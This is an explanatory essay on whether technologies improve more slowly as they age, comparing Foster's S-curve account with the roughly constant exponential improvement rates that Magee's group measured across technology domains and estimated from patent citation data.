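# Do technologies improve more slowly as they age?

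## What does it mean for a technology's improvement rate to fall with age?

Researchers disagree about whether technologies improve more slowly as they age. In the 1980s, the management consultant Richard Foster popularized the view that progress follows an S-curve, starting slowly, speeding up, and then slowing again as the technology nears its limits. Christopher Magee, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his colleagues find instead that a technology's performance tends to grow by about the same percentage every year for decades, though that percentage varies widely between technologies.

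This disagreement is partly about facts, but it also arises because people use "slowing down" to mean several different things, and the data can show one of them without the others.

### Metrics, domains and age

A performance metric is the number researchers use to track a technology, such as watts per kilogram for an electric motor or megabits per dollar for magnetic tape. Most metrics divide something useful by something scarce. Woo and Magee (2017), in *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion*, describe performance as output divided by price or another constraint, such as volume. The division matters because a motor twice the size delivers more power, but it is a better technology only if it delivers more power per kilogram or per dollar.

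Another common measure is the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) use it because it fits many different technologies. They acknowledge that it is crude, because a transistor on a modern chip may perform quite differently from the separate transistors of earlier decades, and the price per transistor leaves out whatever else changed. Counting transistors has a similar weakness. In an essay for the OECD, Kressel argues that shrinking transistors is only one way to improve a chip, and that much research goes into energy efficiency instead.

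Some metrics also have a maximum. A tractor engine cannot get more work from a gallon of fuel than the energy the fuel contains, so progress in horsepower-hours per gallon must eventually slow, even if tractors keep improving in other ways. For such metrics, only the timing of the slowdown is uncertain.

"Technology" can mean a component, a product or a whole industry. Magee's group works with technology domains, each made up of all the artifacts that serve one function using one recognisable body of knowledge. Benson and Magee (2018), in *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making*, treat music sent by post on CDs and music sent over the internet as two domains because, although both distribute audio, the first moves physical matter and the second transmits information by wire. A listener who switched from CDs by post to the internet got a large improvement, even though the postal domain had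 not sped up at all.

In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) follow earlier work in defining a domain's long-term improvement rate as the trend of its record-breaking performances, regardless of what happens to any single company, component or product generation. A component can therefore stop improving while its domain continues to improve.

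A technology's age is the number of years since its introduction, so it depends on whether one dates a product or a component inside it. Woo and Magee's figures for electric motors start in 1881, while home air conditioning, one of the products they match to the motor, reached the market in 1929. In 1950 the air conditioner was 21 years old and the motor inside it was about 70. Plotting motor performance against the air conditioner's age would therefore understate the motor's age by about 50 years.

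### The improvement rate

The improvement rate, written k, is the proportional change in a performance metric per year. If k stays constant, performance follows

Q(t) = Q0 · exp(kt)

where Q0 is performance at the start, Q(t) is performance t years later, and exp is the exponential function. Performance has doubled when exp(kt) equals 2, which happens after ln 2 / k years, or about 0.69 divided by k. Woo and Magee report a k of 36.3% for microprocessors, measured in transistors per chip, so the doubling time is 0.69 / 0.363, or 1.9 years. For electric motors k is 2.9% and doubling takes 24 years.

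Strictly, k is a continuous rate, like interest that compounds at every instant, so a k of 36.3% produces growth of about 44% over a year. The difference is very small for technologies that improve slowly (2.9% becomes 3.0%), and papers in the field usually call k the yearly percentage change without mentioning the distinction.

The table shows seven of the eleven domains for which Woo and Magee list rates, ordered by the year the data begin. The doubling times follow from the formula.

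| Domain | Metric | Years of data | k | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motor | Watts per kilogram | 1881–1993 | 2.9% | 24 years |
| Piston engine | Watts per dollar | 1896–1971 | 7.1% | 9.7 years |
| Tractor engine | Horsepower-hours per gallon | 1920–1964 | 2.8% | 25 years |
| Magnetic tape | Megabits per dollar | 1952–2004 | 24.6% | 2.8 years |
| Microprocessor | Transistors per chip | 1972–2006 | 36.3% | 1.9 years |
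| MRI scanner | Resolution per unit of time and cost | 1980–2006 | 47.5% | 1.5 years |
| Camera sensor | Sensitivity per unit of area | 1987–2008 | 15.6% | 4.5 years |

Each k here is the slope of a single line fitted to all the years in its row, so it cannot show whether the rate changed within that period. Some of these lines are also fitted to very few data points, such as six for MRI.

To see that, researchers plot performance on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal ratios. The step from 10 to 20 is as tall as the step from 1,000 to 2,000, so a technology that improves by the same percentage every year rises by the same height every year. Taking logarithms of both sides of the formula gives ln Q(t) = ln Q0 + kt, which is a straight line with slope k. If the rate of improvement falls, the line flattens.

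All this is hard to see on an ordinary axis. At the rate in the table, the number of transistors on a chip grows roughly 230,000-fold in 34 years. Nearly the whole history therefore lies flat along the bottom of the chart, and progress seems to speed up suddenly in the last few years, even though the rate never changed.

A technology's improvement rate can also rise with age. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* fitted a richer statistical model to six trends that Koh and Magee had treated as approximately exponential in 2006, and found that the doubling times shrank over time. So evidence against a constant rate doesn't necessarily support the S-curve.

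### Absolute and proportional progress

Suppose a metric rises from 100 to 110 in one year and to 120 the next. Its absolute progress is steady at 10 units a year, but its proportional rate of improvement falls from 10% to 9.1%, because the second gain starts from 110. To keep improving at 10% a year, the metric would have to go from 100 to 110, 121 and then about 133, with a larger gain every year.

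The proportional rate k can also fall while absolute gains grow. In the sequence 100, 121, 144, 169, the yearly gains rise from 21 to 23 to 25, which most people would call accelerating progress, but the percentage gains fall from 21% to about 19% and then 17%. On the logistic curve, the standard S-curve, absolute gains grow until performance reaches half its ceiling, while the proportional rate falls from the start. Two people can therefore disagree about whether a technology is maturing if one measures absolute gains and the other measures percentages, even when they use the same data.

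The proportional measure is better for comparing technologies because a gain of ten watts per kilogram and a gain of ten megabits per dollar have no common scale, while gains of 3% and 25% do. Percentage gains are also the same whether engine power is measured in watts or horsepower.

Whether improvement rates fall with age also matters for competition between technologies. *Decomposition and Analysis of Technological domains for better understanding of Technological Structure* (2016) argues that, because rates are reasonably consistent over time, a domain that improves much faster than its competitor will almost always overtake it eventually. If a newcomer starts with a tenth of the incumbent's performance and has a k of 30%, against 10% for the incumbent, it catches up in ln 10 / 0.20, or about 11.5 years. This calculation assumes that both rates stay constant. If only the newcomer's rate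 falls with age, it will catch up later and may never do so.

Absolute progress matters to a household that wants a lower electricity bill, because a 10% cut saves less money on a small bill than on a large one. But Magee's group makes a claim about percentages, and only a falling percentage contradicts it.

### Performance curves and adoption curves

The best-known S-curve in the study of technology describes adoption, the share of potential users who have taken up a product, rather than performance. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, the landline telephone took 60 years to reach 80% adoption, electric power took 33 and colour television took 15. Adoption curves have to level off because a share cannot exceed 100%. Sellers run out of new customers, which economists call market saturation.

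Performance curves and adoption curves are easy to confuse because they cover the same products over the same decades. Benson and Magee also link the two, proposing that adoption takes off around the time a new technology's performance catches up with that of the one it replaces. In their account, internet music improves exponentially for years while hardly anyone uses it, and adoption takes off only after it overtakes CDs sent by post in the amount of music delivered per dollar. The rate of improvement need not change when adoption starts or when the market later fills up.

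Woo and Magee tested whether improvement slows as a technology ages. For 18 products, from the car to the MRI scanner, they compared the improvement rate of the underlying technology domain up to the year the product reached 10% of its market with the rate up to the year it reached 50%. The rate was lower over the longer period in ten cases and higher in eight, close to the even split expected by chance. They conclude that adoption slows because markets saturate, while improvement continues.

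The conclusion is plausible, but the test is weak. Both periods begin in the same year, so the longer one contains the shorter, and fast early progress raises the figure for the longer period. The comparison also stops at half the market, before adoption had begun to slow. On average, these products were still spreading faster between 30% and 50% of the market than between 10% and 30%.

The individual series vary more than the overall result. For electric motors, k is 5.5% over 1881–1929 and 2.9% over 1881–1993, which is consistent with a slowdown. For magnetic tape, it is 10.5% over 1952–1984 and 24.6% over 1952–2004, which is consistent with a speedup. Five of the ten falls come from electric motors because five household appliances share that domain, though Woo and Magee say that leaving out such shared domains did not change their result.

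### Three questions under one name

The question of whether technologies improve more slowly as they age can be about one technology over its life. To answer it, researchers would follow a single domain for decades and check whether its k falls as it ages. This is the plainest sense of slowing with age, but also the hardest to test, because it requires long, consistent records, which exist for motors, chips and few other technologies.

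The question can also be about old technologies compared with new ones. In the table, the three domains whose data begin before 1950 all improve by less than 8% a year, and the four that begin later all improve by more than 15%. The table would look the same if each technology improved at its own constant rate for its whole life, so it doesn't show that technologies slow down as they age. Similarly, a census may find fewer university degrees among people of eighty than among people of thirty because the two groups grew up in different times, not because people lose their degrees as they get older. A technology's vintage, the calendar year of its introduction, may matter more than its age. So may its kind, since the old domains convert energy and the newer ones mostly handle information.

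The remaining question is whether returns to effort fall, meaning that the same amount of research produces less improvement than it used to. Effort is the resources put into improving a technology, which researchers measure in money, person-years, patents, production or computing power. This question is closest to Foster's own. *Choosing Technology* (Gans, Kearney and colleagues, 2020) restates his argument that research on a young technology yields little visible improvement, then becomes far more productive, and then yields less again near physical or design limits. His curve has effort on the horizontal axis. *Technology S-curves in renewable energy alternatives* (Schilling and Esmundo, 2009) likewise reports that performance plotted against money or effort most often gives an S-shape. Magee's straight lines have calendar time on the horizontal axis, so a bend in a curve plotted against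 effort does not by itself contradict them.

Whether a technology's improvement rate falls with age can depend on whether it is measured against time or research effort. The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years for half a century, a pattern known as Moore's law. The OECD, citing work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors, reports that the research effort behind those doublings grew nearly twentyfold over the same period. The yearly rate of improvement therefore held steady, even though each percentage point of improvement eventually took nearly twenty times as much research effort.

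The blog Slate Star Codex asks whether that comparison is fair, since it sets a percentage gain in transistors against an absolute number of scientists. At the blog's figure of 35% a year, transistor density grows about 700,000-fold in 45 years. With eighteen times as many researchers, each would be adding about 40,000 times as much density per year as a researcher did at the start, even though productivity per researcher fell eighteenfold when measured by percentage growth.

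Both calculations are correct, but the percentage count is the relevant one for predicting whether k will stay constant, because it gives the number of researchers the next doubling will need. If each doubling needs more researchers than the last, k can stay constant only while the workforce grows, and it would fall once that growth stopped, whatever the technology's age.

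## Why did Foster and others expect progress to slow as a technology matures?

In *Innovation*, a book for managers, Foster (1986) explained why returns to research rise and then fall over a technology's life. At first a research team is learning how the technique works, and most of what it tries fails. Once the team understands the technique, it can work on well-defined problems. Later it reaches a limit set by nature or by the technology's design.

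Suppose a technology's performance ceiling is 100 and a team records performance after every 20 person-years of work. On a logistic curve the readings might be 5, 12, 27, 50, 73, 88 and 95, so the gains are 7, 15, 23, 23, 15 and 7. A company that puts in 20 person-years every year goes from 5 to 95 in six years, while one that puts in two takes sixty. On Foster's account, a technology doesn't mature if nobody works on it, however old it gets.

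Effort is hard to measure, though, and some charts of effort actually show time. In the MIT course *Managing Innovation & Entrepreneurship*, Murray (2008) plots the data rate of oil-drilling instruments against "R&D effort", but measures effort in product generations of about three years each. Research spending is also an imperfect measure of effort. US approvals of new drugs fell after the late 1990s while research spending rose, which looks like the top of an S-curve. But Murray points out that part of the rise in spending came from inflation in the price of biomedical research, and that approvals had been unusually high in the 1990s because the regulator was clearing a backlog.

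### What the cases measured

The most detailed case in Murray's course is the conversion of naphthalene into phthalic anhydride, a chemical used in paints and soft plastics. The course plots the selectivity yield, roughly the share of the consumed naphthalene that becomes phthalic anhydride, against cumulative person-years of research. Between 1940 and 1958, scientists at Allied Chemical, Monsanto, Chevron and other companies put in about 100 person-years, and the yield rose steadily. Between 1958 and 1972, they put in another 70 but achieved little, and eventually progress stopped.

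Those figures work out to about 5.6 person-years of effort per year in the first period and 5 in the second. Effort hardly fell, so progress slowed whether measured against time or effort. But yield has an upper limit, as does a tractor engine's work per gallon, so a process that starts at 80% can improve by only a quarter.

Allied Chemical kept working on making phthalic anhydride from naphthalene, although a rival raw material, orthoxylene, had a higher maximum yield. A naphthalene molecule has ten carbon atoms and phthalic anhydride has eight, so some of the naphthalene is always wasted. A pound of naphthalene yields at most about 1.2 pounds of product and a pound of orthoxylene about 1.4, an advantage that Murray puts at 20%. Research on naphthalene could not close that gap. But orthoxylene also cost about 20% more until the early 1960s, when oil refineries began to supply more of it,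 so Allied's choice looks worse now than it did in 1955.

For the artificial heart, another of Foster's cases, the chart in Murray's course shows survival time in weeks against cumulative laboratory-years of work. It covers only early development, up to the Jarvik heart, so it is relevant to Foster's claim that young technologies improve slowly at first, but not to whether progress slows at the end. The course also uses sailing ships as an example of a physical limit, the power of the wind, but gives no measured curve for them.

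### Physical limits

Foster argued that progress slows because nature sets a maximum and the work gets harder close to it. This can happen, for example, if each round of research removes the same fraction of the remaining loss. If each round halves the waste in a process that loses 20% of its raw material, the waste falls to 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%. The yield rises from 80% to 90%, 95% and 97.5%, so the proportional gains shrink from 12.5% to 5.6% and then 2.6%.

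The same process looks different if the metric is waste, which halves every time. A manager who pays to dispose of by-products would see no slowdown. So a physical limit guarantees a falling improvement rate only for metrics that approach it.

Most limits also apply to a particular design rather than to the job it does. Murray's examples include copper wire, which can carry only so much information, and she traces such limits to broad technical choices, such as analog or digital. Glass fibre can do the same job as copper but has a different limit. Foster's argument about limits is therefore most convincing for a single technique, such as making one chemical from one raw material, and much less convincing for a function like communication.

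### Scale and complexity

Devendra Sahal, who wrote on technical change in the early 1980s, attributed the limit to the growth of the machine itself. Engineers often improve a machine by making it bigger, but its parts don't all respond to size in the same way. If a shipbuilder doubles every dimension of a mast, its weight increases eightfold but its cross-sectional area only fourfold, so each square inch of wood carries twice the load. The builder can thicken the mast, which adds more weight, or brace it, which adds more parts. Extra parts complicate the design because the number of possible interactions grows quickly, from 45 pairs with ten parts to 190 with twenty. At some size the design becomes unworkable, even though a better ship is still physically possible.

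The seven-masted schooner Thomas W. Lawson, for example, was too big for the way it was built. According to Ocean Navigator, a sailing magazine, its sails weighed nearly 18 tons dry, and when wet they made the ship unstable and very hard to handle. It was wrecked off the Isles of Scilly in 1907, and nobody has built another seven-masted schooner. But the ship made money for its owners, and a wreck in a gale after an anchor chain broke is weak evidence about the limits of sail in general.

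Disposable diapers had the same problem on a smaller scale. In Murray's account, the absorbent core of early diapers had to be bulkier to hold more liquid, and parents and shops disliked the bulk. Superabsorbent polymers, patented in 1966 and introduced in diapers in 1974, made it possible to increase absorbency without adding bulk, and a long run of improvements followed. A limit of Sahal's kind can therefore hold for years and then disappear when someone finds a better material.

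### Running out of combinations

Invention can also be seen as a search through combinations of existing components. In *Recombinant Uncertainty in Technological Search*, Fleming (2001) uses this idea to explain why invention is so unpredictable. He argues that inventors who experiment with unfamiliar components or combinations produce less useful inventions on average, but that their results vary more, so both failures and breakthroughs become more common.

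This leads to a slowdown only if the useful combinations run out. Ten components, for example, can form only 45 pairs. Inventors try the most promising pairs first, so later ones tend to be worse, and after the forty-fifth no pairs are left. Inventors who keep to familiar components would then get dependable but shrinking gains and give up most of their chance of a breakthrough.

The explanation's weak point is its assumption that the stock of components is fixed. Adding an eleventh component to ten creates ten new pairs, and a successful combination can itself become a component in later inventions. Exhaustion slows a technology only if inventors use up good combinations faster than new components make more possible, and Fleming's argument about uncertainty doesn't show whether they do. The explanation is more plausible for a narrow technique, which can use few outside ideas, than for a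 field like computing, which draws on materials, optics, mathematics and much else.

### Researchers who move on

Progress can also slow because people stop working on a technology. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Managing the Innovation Process*, the innovation scholar James Utterback holds that development eventually slows as effort shifts to a newer technology.

This is a different kind of slowdown from Foster's. Suppose each person-year improves a product by 1%. A team of ten improves it by about 10% a year, and if six of them leave, the rate drops to about 4%. The technology appears to mature, although each person-year still improves the product by 1%. So researchers leaving can explain why Magee's k might fall with age, but not a bend in Foster's curve. It also explains little in the naphthalene case, where person-years per year barely fell.

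The S-curve may also be self-fulfilling. If managers believe that a technology is near its limit, they cut its budget, progress slows, and they seem to have been right. Clayton Christensen, who tested the curve on disk drives, made this objection in 1992. Managers may instead work harder to improve a technology when a new one threatens it. This is called the sailing-ship effect, after the shipbuilders who supposedly improved their sailing ships faster once steam threatened them. It would delay a slowdown, or even reverse it for a while.

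### Exploring and exploiting

Gans and colleagues see a paradox in these explanations, which treat the curve as something that happens to firms. Foster says the curve is flat at first because firms are exploring, or learning about options whose value they don't yet know. He says it steepens once they begin to exploit, or turn what they know into better products. But if firms' decisions produce the curve's shape, firms can't take that shape as given when they decide what to do.

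Their solution is that a start-up picks one S-curve from a range of possible ones. If it explores briefly, it has a product early but levels off at a low ceiling. If it explores for longer, it waits, spends more and can reach a higher one. In the simplest version of their model, performance is zero during T years of exploration and then jumps to a ceiling, which they set equal to T. The firm chooses T to maximise

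Π(T) / (1 + δ)^T − c(T)

where Π(T) is the profit from a technology with that ceiling, δ is the rate at which the firm discounts future money, and c(T) is the cost of exploring. To take an easy case, let profit be proportional to T and let exploration cost nothing. The best T is then 1 / ln(1 + δ), which comes to 10.5 years at a discount rate of 10% and 5.5 years at 20%. The less patient firm ends up with about half the performance, although both started with the same science. In the full model, a tight budget or a high risk of imitation also shortens exploration.

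Gans and colleagues argue that a firm that begins with a modest product often won't go back to exploring later, even though it could, because a better product would replace the profits it already earns from the first one. Success with a limited version of a technology can therefore leave a firm stuck at a level of performance far below any physical limit.

Their main example is electric cars. Better Place and Tesla both bet on lithium-ion batteries in the late 2000s. Better Place took the batteries as they were and built a network of stations where drivers could swap an empty one for a full one. It sold fewer than 1,500 cars and went into liquidation in 2013, after an investment of more than $1 billion. Tesla began with an expensive sports car, kept developing the batteries, and had a mass-market car by 2018. But the comparison involves only two firms, which differed in many other ways, and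 the outcome is already known. Gans and colleagues also give a case that went the other way. In the race to make human insulin in the 1970s, Genentech's simpler method beat Biogen's more exploratory one.

A laboratory experiment they cite, by Florian Ederer and Gustavo Manso, is better evidence that incentives matter. Participants ran a simulated lemonade stand, with the same opportunity but different pay schemes. Of those paid according to profits throughout, 40% found the best location, compared with 80% of those paid only for profits in the second half, whose early failures didn't reduce their pay.

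The model doesn't explain why progress should follow an S-curve. Gans and colleagues start from the standard logistic formula and simplify it, so they assume the levelling off. They also set the ceiling equal to the time spent exploring, which means a firm could raise it indefinitely by exploring for longer. No amount of exploring would have done that with naphthalene. Their argument is best at explaining why one firm stalls while another continues to improve, in which case the technology as a whole need not slow down. For example, they report that the cost of lithium-ion batteries fell by 90% between 2010 and 2018, the period in which Better Place failed.

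### When to switch

Beyond the curve's inflection point, where it stops getting steeper, each person-year produces less progress than the one before. A younger technology may still have its steep stretch ahead. Foster therefore advised managers to move research money to the younger technology once the old one has passed its inflection point, rather than waiting until it has visibly stalled. Established companies tend to wait, which gives new companies an opening. In an interview in Consulting Magazine's *guru built for destruction* (2008), Foster described periods of "technological discontinuity" as the times when competitive leadership changes hands.

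The inflection point alone is a poor signal to switch technologies, because returns are highest there. In the example at the start of this section, a team at 50 points gains 23 from its next 20 person-years, while a team at 5 points with a new technology on an identical curve gains 7. A firm that switched at the inflection point would give up the best returns available and half of the old technology's potential. Switching makes sense only if the new technology has a higher ceiling or some other advantage, such as cost, and the firm can wait for it to improve. Managers have to estimate these things separately, usually when the new technology has little track record.

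An old technology can also recover. Sood and Tellis, two marketing scholars, describe how gas-discharge lighting stagnated and lost its lead to arc-discharge lighting, which improved every few years. After almost 20 years, gas discharge improved substantially and took the lead again. A manager who had followed the switching rule would have abandoned what proved to be the better technology.

Foster used the curve to make a forecast at least once. Gans and colleagues report that he studied how much DRAM, the standard memory chip in computers, improved per unit of effort, and predicted that competitive advantage would pass from memory chip makers to software companies. They say he was right. But his forecast was about which companies would do well, and it could come true even if improvement in memory chips did not slow. The slides from MIT OpenCourseWare end with the question of whether the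 S-curve has ever produced an accurate forecast.

### Cases chosen after the event

Gans and colleagues name artificial hearts, polymer chemicals, tyre cords and memory chips among Foster's cases, and MIT OpenCourseWare adds pocket watches. Neither source gives the total number of cases or Foster's rule for choosing them, so the cases show that some technologies have followed an S-curve, but not how many do. Anyone who picks examples from technologies that have already stalled, such as naphthalene, will always find that progress slowed. Gas-discharge lighting would have supported Foster's view while it was stagnant, but would have counted against it once progress resumed.

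The early part of the curve has a similar problem. As Gans and colleagues restate the theory, technologies that are "ultimately impactful" reach the inflection point. A technology that never takes off doesn't count against this version of the theory, because it wasn't impactful. While progress is still slow, nobody can tell whether a technology will take off.

Andersen, who looked for S-shaped growth in long series of patents, complained that hardly anyone had traced individual technologies this way since the 1930s, and that for lack of evidence the S-curve was "still merely an image or metaphor". Murray, who teaches the curve, tells her students to use it to start a discussion and not treat it as "scientific reality". Her advice seems about right for the evidence in Foster's cases. His reasoning about limits is sound for a narrow technique with a bounded metric. To learn whether it holds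 more widely, researchers had to follow whole industries, including the technologies that kept improving, as Christensen did with disk drives and Rebecca Henderson did with the optical equipment that prints computer chips.

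## What did Magee and his colleagues find?

Magee and his colleagues measured performance in 28 technology domains and found roughly exponential growth in all of them, from about 3% a year in the slowest to 65% in the fastest. The results support steady percentage growth as a good rough description of how these technologies improved, but they are weaker evidence that each rate stayed constant. When the group later estimated rates for 1,757 domains, it assumed that each rate was constant.

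### From information technology to 28 domains

The programme began with two papers by Koh and Magee, a 2006 paper on information technology and a 2008 paper on energy technology. They called their method a functional approach because they tracked how well people could do a job, such as storing information, regardless of the device used. The job remains even when a device, such as the punched card, disappears.

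*Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), by Basnet and Magee, places these papers in a tradition that began with Gordon Moore, who compared successive chip designs over calendar time. In an older tradition, dating from Theodore Wright's work in 1936, researchers track how a product's cost falls as a factory makes more of it.

Magee, Basnet and colleagues brought the work together in a working paper, *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (2014), which covers 28 domains. They concluded that Moore's approach describes long-term change better when the data come from many designs, while Wright's may suit a single design made in one factory. They published a journal article with the same title in 2016.

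Later papers disagree about how many performance metrics the study used. Basnet and Magee give 73 and cite the working paper, while Woo and Magee give 71 and cite the article. The group may have dropped two metrics between the versions. The difference hardly affects the published rates, because the group reports one metric and one rate for each domain.

### How the group measures a domain

Each domain is limited to one body of knowledge, so magnetic, optical and semiconductor data storage count as three of the 28 domains, and incandescent and LED lighting count as two more. Incandescent lighting improved by 4.5% a year and LEDs by 36.2%, but the figures aren't strictly comparable because the group measured incandescent light per dollar and LED light per lamp.

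To choose a metric, the group starts with what the technology does and adds whatever affects a buyer's decision. Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, give the example of watts per dollar for solar panels. Woo and Magee report that k is similar whether the group divides performance by price or by another constraint, such as volume. But some metrics include no such constraint. For wireless communication, the group uses kilobits per second, and a faster link might simply cost more or use more radio spectrum.

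None of the metrics is a percentage with a built-in maximum, as the yield of the naphthalene process is. For solar panels, the group uses watts per dollar rather than the share of sunlight turned into electricity. This is reasonable, since most buyers care more about the price of electricity than about the physics of the panel. But it means part of the disagreement between Foster and Magee comes from measuring different things.

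Benson and Magee collected the data by searching scientific articles, magazines and industry reports for long performance series. Benson used the rates for all 28 domains in his MIT thesis, *Cross-domain comparison of quantitative technology improvement using patent derived characteristics*. This method of collecting data could favour technologies that keep improving, because people have more reason to keep publishing figures for them. Benson and Magee suggest that domains which improve quickly are more likely to attract development, patents and researchers. Foster's examples may be biased the other way, towards technologies that stalled.

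The group then keeps only record-setting data points. Suppose new motors in five successive years deliver 100, 110, 105, 120 and 118 watts per kilogram. The group would keep 100, 110 and 120, because a weaker motor doesn't make the stronger ones already on sale any worse. This is a sensible way to track the best available performance, but it can hide a slowdown at the end of a series. If no motor beats 120 over the next twenty years, those years add no points, and the slope of the fitted line won't fall unless a new record eventually arrives.

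Finally, the group fits a straight line to the logarithm of performance and checks the fit. One check is r², the share of the variation in the data that the line accounts for. A value of 1 means that every point lies on the line, and the group counts anything above 0.7 as good. A high r² is weak evidence that the rate was constant, because data that follow a gentle curve can also have a high r². The 2014 working paper adds confidence intervals from two statistical tests. A confidence interval is the range of values that fits the data reasonably well, and it tends to be wide when the points are few or widely scattered.

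### Rates from 3% to 65%

All 28 domains passed these checks. In *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains*, Triulzi and Magee (2020) published the data series used to calculate the rates and added two domains, permanent magnets and hybrid corn. Five of the original domains show how much the rates and the data vary.

| Domain | Metric | Years of data | Data points | k | r² |
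|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical data transmission | Data rate times distance, per dollar | 1988–2002 | 13 | 65.1% | 0.93 |
| Genome sequencing | Base pairs per dollar | 1970–2004 | 7 | 29.3% | 0.91 |
| Solar panels | Watts per dollar | 1968–2009 | 35 | 9.5% | 0.94 |
| Batteries | Watt-hours per kilogram | 1970–2004 | 13 | 7.0% | 0.95 |
| Milling machines | Horsepower relative to accuracy | 1939–2012 | 6 | 3.4% | 0.96 |

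At these rates, optical transmission doubles its performance in about 13 months, while milling machines take 20 years. Electric motors improve the slowest of the 28 domains, at 3.1% a year. The nine domains that supply, store or transmit power all improve by less than 15% a year. Of the eight that store, transmit or process information, seven improve by more than 27% a year. The exception is data transmission over electrical wires, at 14.3%. Its data series begins in 1858.

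The differences between domains are too large to be explained by measurement error. Even if the true rate for batteries were twice the published one, it would be less than half the rate for genome sequencing. The individual rates are less certain. Seven of the 28 domains have only five to seven data points, and the fastest rate, for optical transmission, comes from the shortest series, which covers 14 years.

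The table lists the years each published series covers, but the fitted line may cover fewer of them. Triulzi and Magee explain that for long series the group used only data from after 1976 where it could, to match its patent data. The published k for an old technology may therefore describe only its later decades. That k can be used to compare the technology with newer ones over the same years, but not to tell whether it improved faster when it was young.

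Magee and his colleagues describe their findings cautiously. In their 2016 article, they warn that the exponential is "not perfect" even where r² exceeds 0.9, and recommend treating it as a starting point for more complex but nearly exponential descriptions. In their 2018 paper on investment decisions, Benson and Magee call the rates "roughly time independent". A rate could drift by a few percentage points over several decades and still fit that description. Such a drift would make a large difference to batteries, whose rate is 7%, and much less to optical transmission.

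### Estimating rates from patents

Most technologies have no long performance record. According to MIT News, the patents in the 30 measured domains make up less than 15% of all US patents. Benson and Magee say that a search for performance data can take more than 30 hours and may find nothing. They therefore looked for patent characteristics that could indicate how fast a domain improves. An experienced user could calculate these characteristics in less than three hours.

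They found a domain's patents by combining two classifications, one American and one international, that the US patent office assigned to each patent. For milling machines, they took the patents in both American class 409 and international class B23C. A patent that both systems place under the same subject is likely to be relevant.

They then compared ten patent characteristics with the measured rates. The best single indicator was the average number of citations that a domain's patents received within three years of publication, which had a correlation of 0.76 with k. Domains with newer patents also tended to improve faster, with a correlation of 0.54. The number of patents, which Benson and Magee used as a measure of effort, had no statistically significant relationship with k.

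Their preferred formula combines early citations with the average publication year. As *Decomposition and Analysis of Technological domains for better understanding of Technological Structure* writes it,

k = −31.1285 + 0.0155 × (average publication year) + 0.1406 × (average citations within three years)

with k as a fraction, so that 0.10 means 10%. One more early citation per patent adds 14 percentage points to the estimate. An average publication year one year later adds about 1.6 points. The formula accounts for 64% of the variation in k among the 28 domains. Benson and Magee estimate that even a perfect theory would account for only 80% to 84%, because the measured rates are themselves imprecise.

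Because of its date term, the formula is safer for comparing domains at one time than for following one domain over time. The average publication year of a domain's patents moves forward as new ones are added. A five-year shift, with early citations unchanged, raises the estimated k by almost 8 percentage points, even if the technology is improving no faster.

Benson and Magee also checked whether the relationship held without recent patents. It held when they left out up to 12 years of them, which suggests that someone in 2001 could have picked out many of the faster domains. But they compared the earlier patents with the same fixed k for each domain, so this check couldn't show whether any domain had slowed down.

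Triulzi, Alstott and Magee later found a better indicator, the centrality of patents in the citation network. If patent C cites patent B, and B cites patent A, then B lies on the path between A and C. A patent that lies on many such paths is central. Domains whose patents cite central patents tend to improve faster, possibly because they can use advances from many other fields.

Older patents have had more time to collect citations, and citation habits differ between fields, so comparing raw centrality would be unfair. The researchers shuffled the citations a thousand times, keeping the number and age of each patent's citations the same. They compared each patent's real centrality with its centrality in the shuffled networks, and ranked the result from 0 to 1 against other patents of the same year. A domain's average score has a correlation of 0.8 with the logarithm of its improvement rate.

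The individual estimates can still be far off. In Triulzi and Magee's data, the estimated rate is at least twice or less than half the measured rate for nine of the 30 domains. For electronic computation, the estimate is 102% and the measured rate is 33%. For genome sequencing, the estimate is 12% and the measured rate is 29%. The researchers fitted the formula to all 30 domains, so errors for other technologies could well be larger.

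Hybrid corn shows how patent practice can distort an estimate. In *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn*, Barry, Triulzi and Magee (2017) used yields from patents and state field tests and found that bushels per acre grew by 1.2% to 2.4% a year over about three decades. Patents filed before 2008 gave an estimate of 1.5%, which is within that range. When they included later patents, the estimate no longer matched the field results. They attribute the mismatch to a change in how companies patented corn from 2008 onwards. A forecaster in 2010 would have had trouble distinguishing that change from a change in the corn itself.

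### Estimates for 1,757 domains

Singh and colleagues applied the centrality method to almost the entire US patent system. They started with about 5.1 million patents granted between 1976 and 2015 and paired each American patent class with each international one. A pair counted as a domain if it contained at least 100 patents and more than chance would produce.

For example, the American class for image projectors contains 9,282 patents, and the international class for electrical switchboards contains 5,147. If the two classifications were unrelated, about nine patents would appear in both. Only two do, so the researchers rejected the pair. When a patent belonged to several domains, they assigned it to the largest one. This left 1,757 domains that together contain 97% of the patents.

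They then estimated each domain's rate from its average centrality, X:

k = c · exp(6.22X − 4.97)

where c is a correction for fitting the formula to logarithms. Without the correction, a centrality of 0.5 gives a rate of about 15%, and 0.6 gives 29%. A modest error in centrality can therefore nearly double the estimate or halve it.

The estimates range from 1.9% a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 228.8% for network management in client-server software. (The paper's conclusion gives the minimum as 1.5%, but its abstract and summary statistics support 1.9%.) The average is 19%, but a small number of very fast domains raise it, and more than 60% of domains improve by less than 12.5%. Candles, handles and clothes hangers are among the slowest. The 20 fastest all involve software.

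The ranking is more believable than the highest numbers. Software patents cite one another across many fields, and programmers can often change one part of a program without rebuilding the rest, so fast improvement is plausible. But the estimates for the 20 fastest domains are all above 140%, far beyond the highest measured rate used to fit the formula, which was 65%. A k of 228.8% means that performance grows almost tenfold every year, or more than eight billion-fold in a decade. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have rarely, if ever, measured long-term performance in large parts of software, so there is little data to check these estimates against.

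Singh and colleagues note that their estimates have a similar distribution to the measured rates of about 53 technologies studied by J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond. This is somewhat reassuring about the estimates as a whole, but it is little evidence that the estimate for any particular domain is right, because a method that swapped the rates for candles and computers would produce the same distribution.

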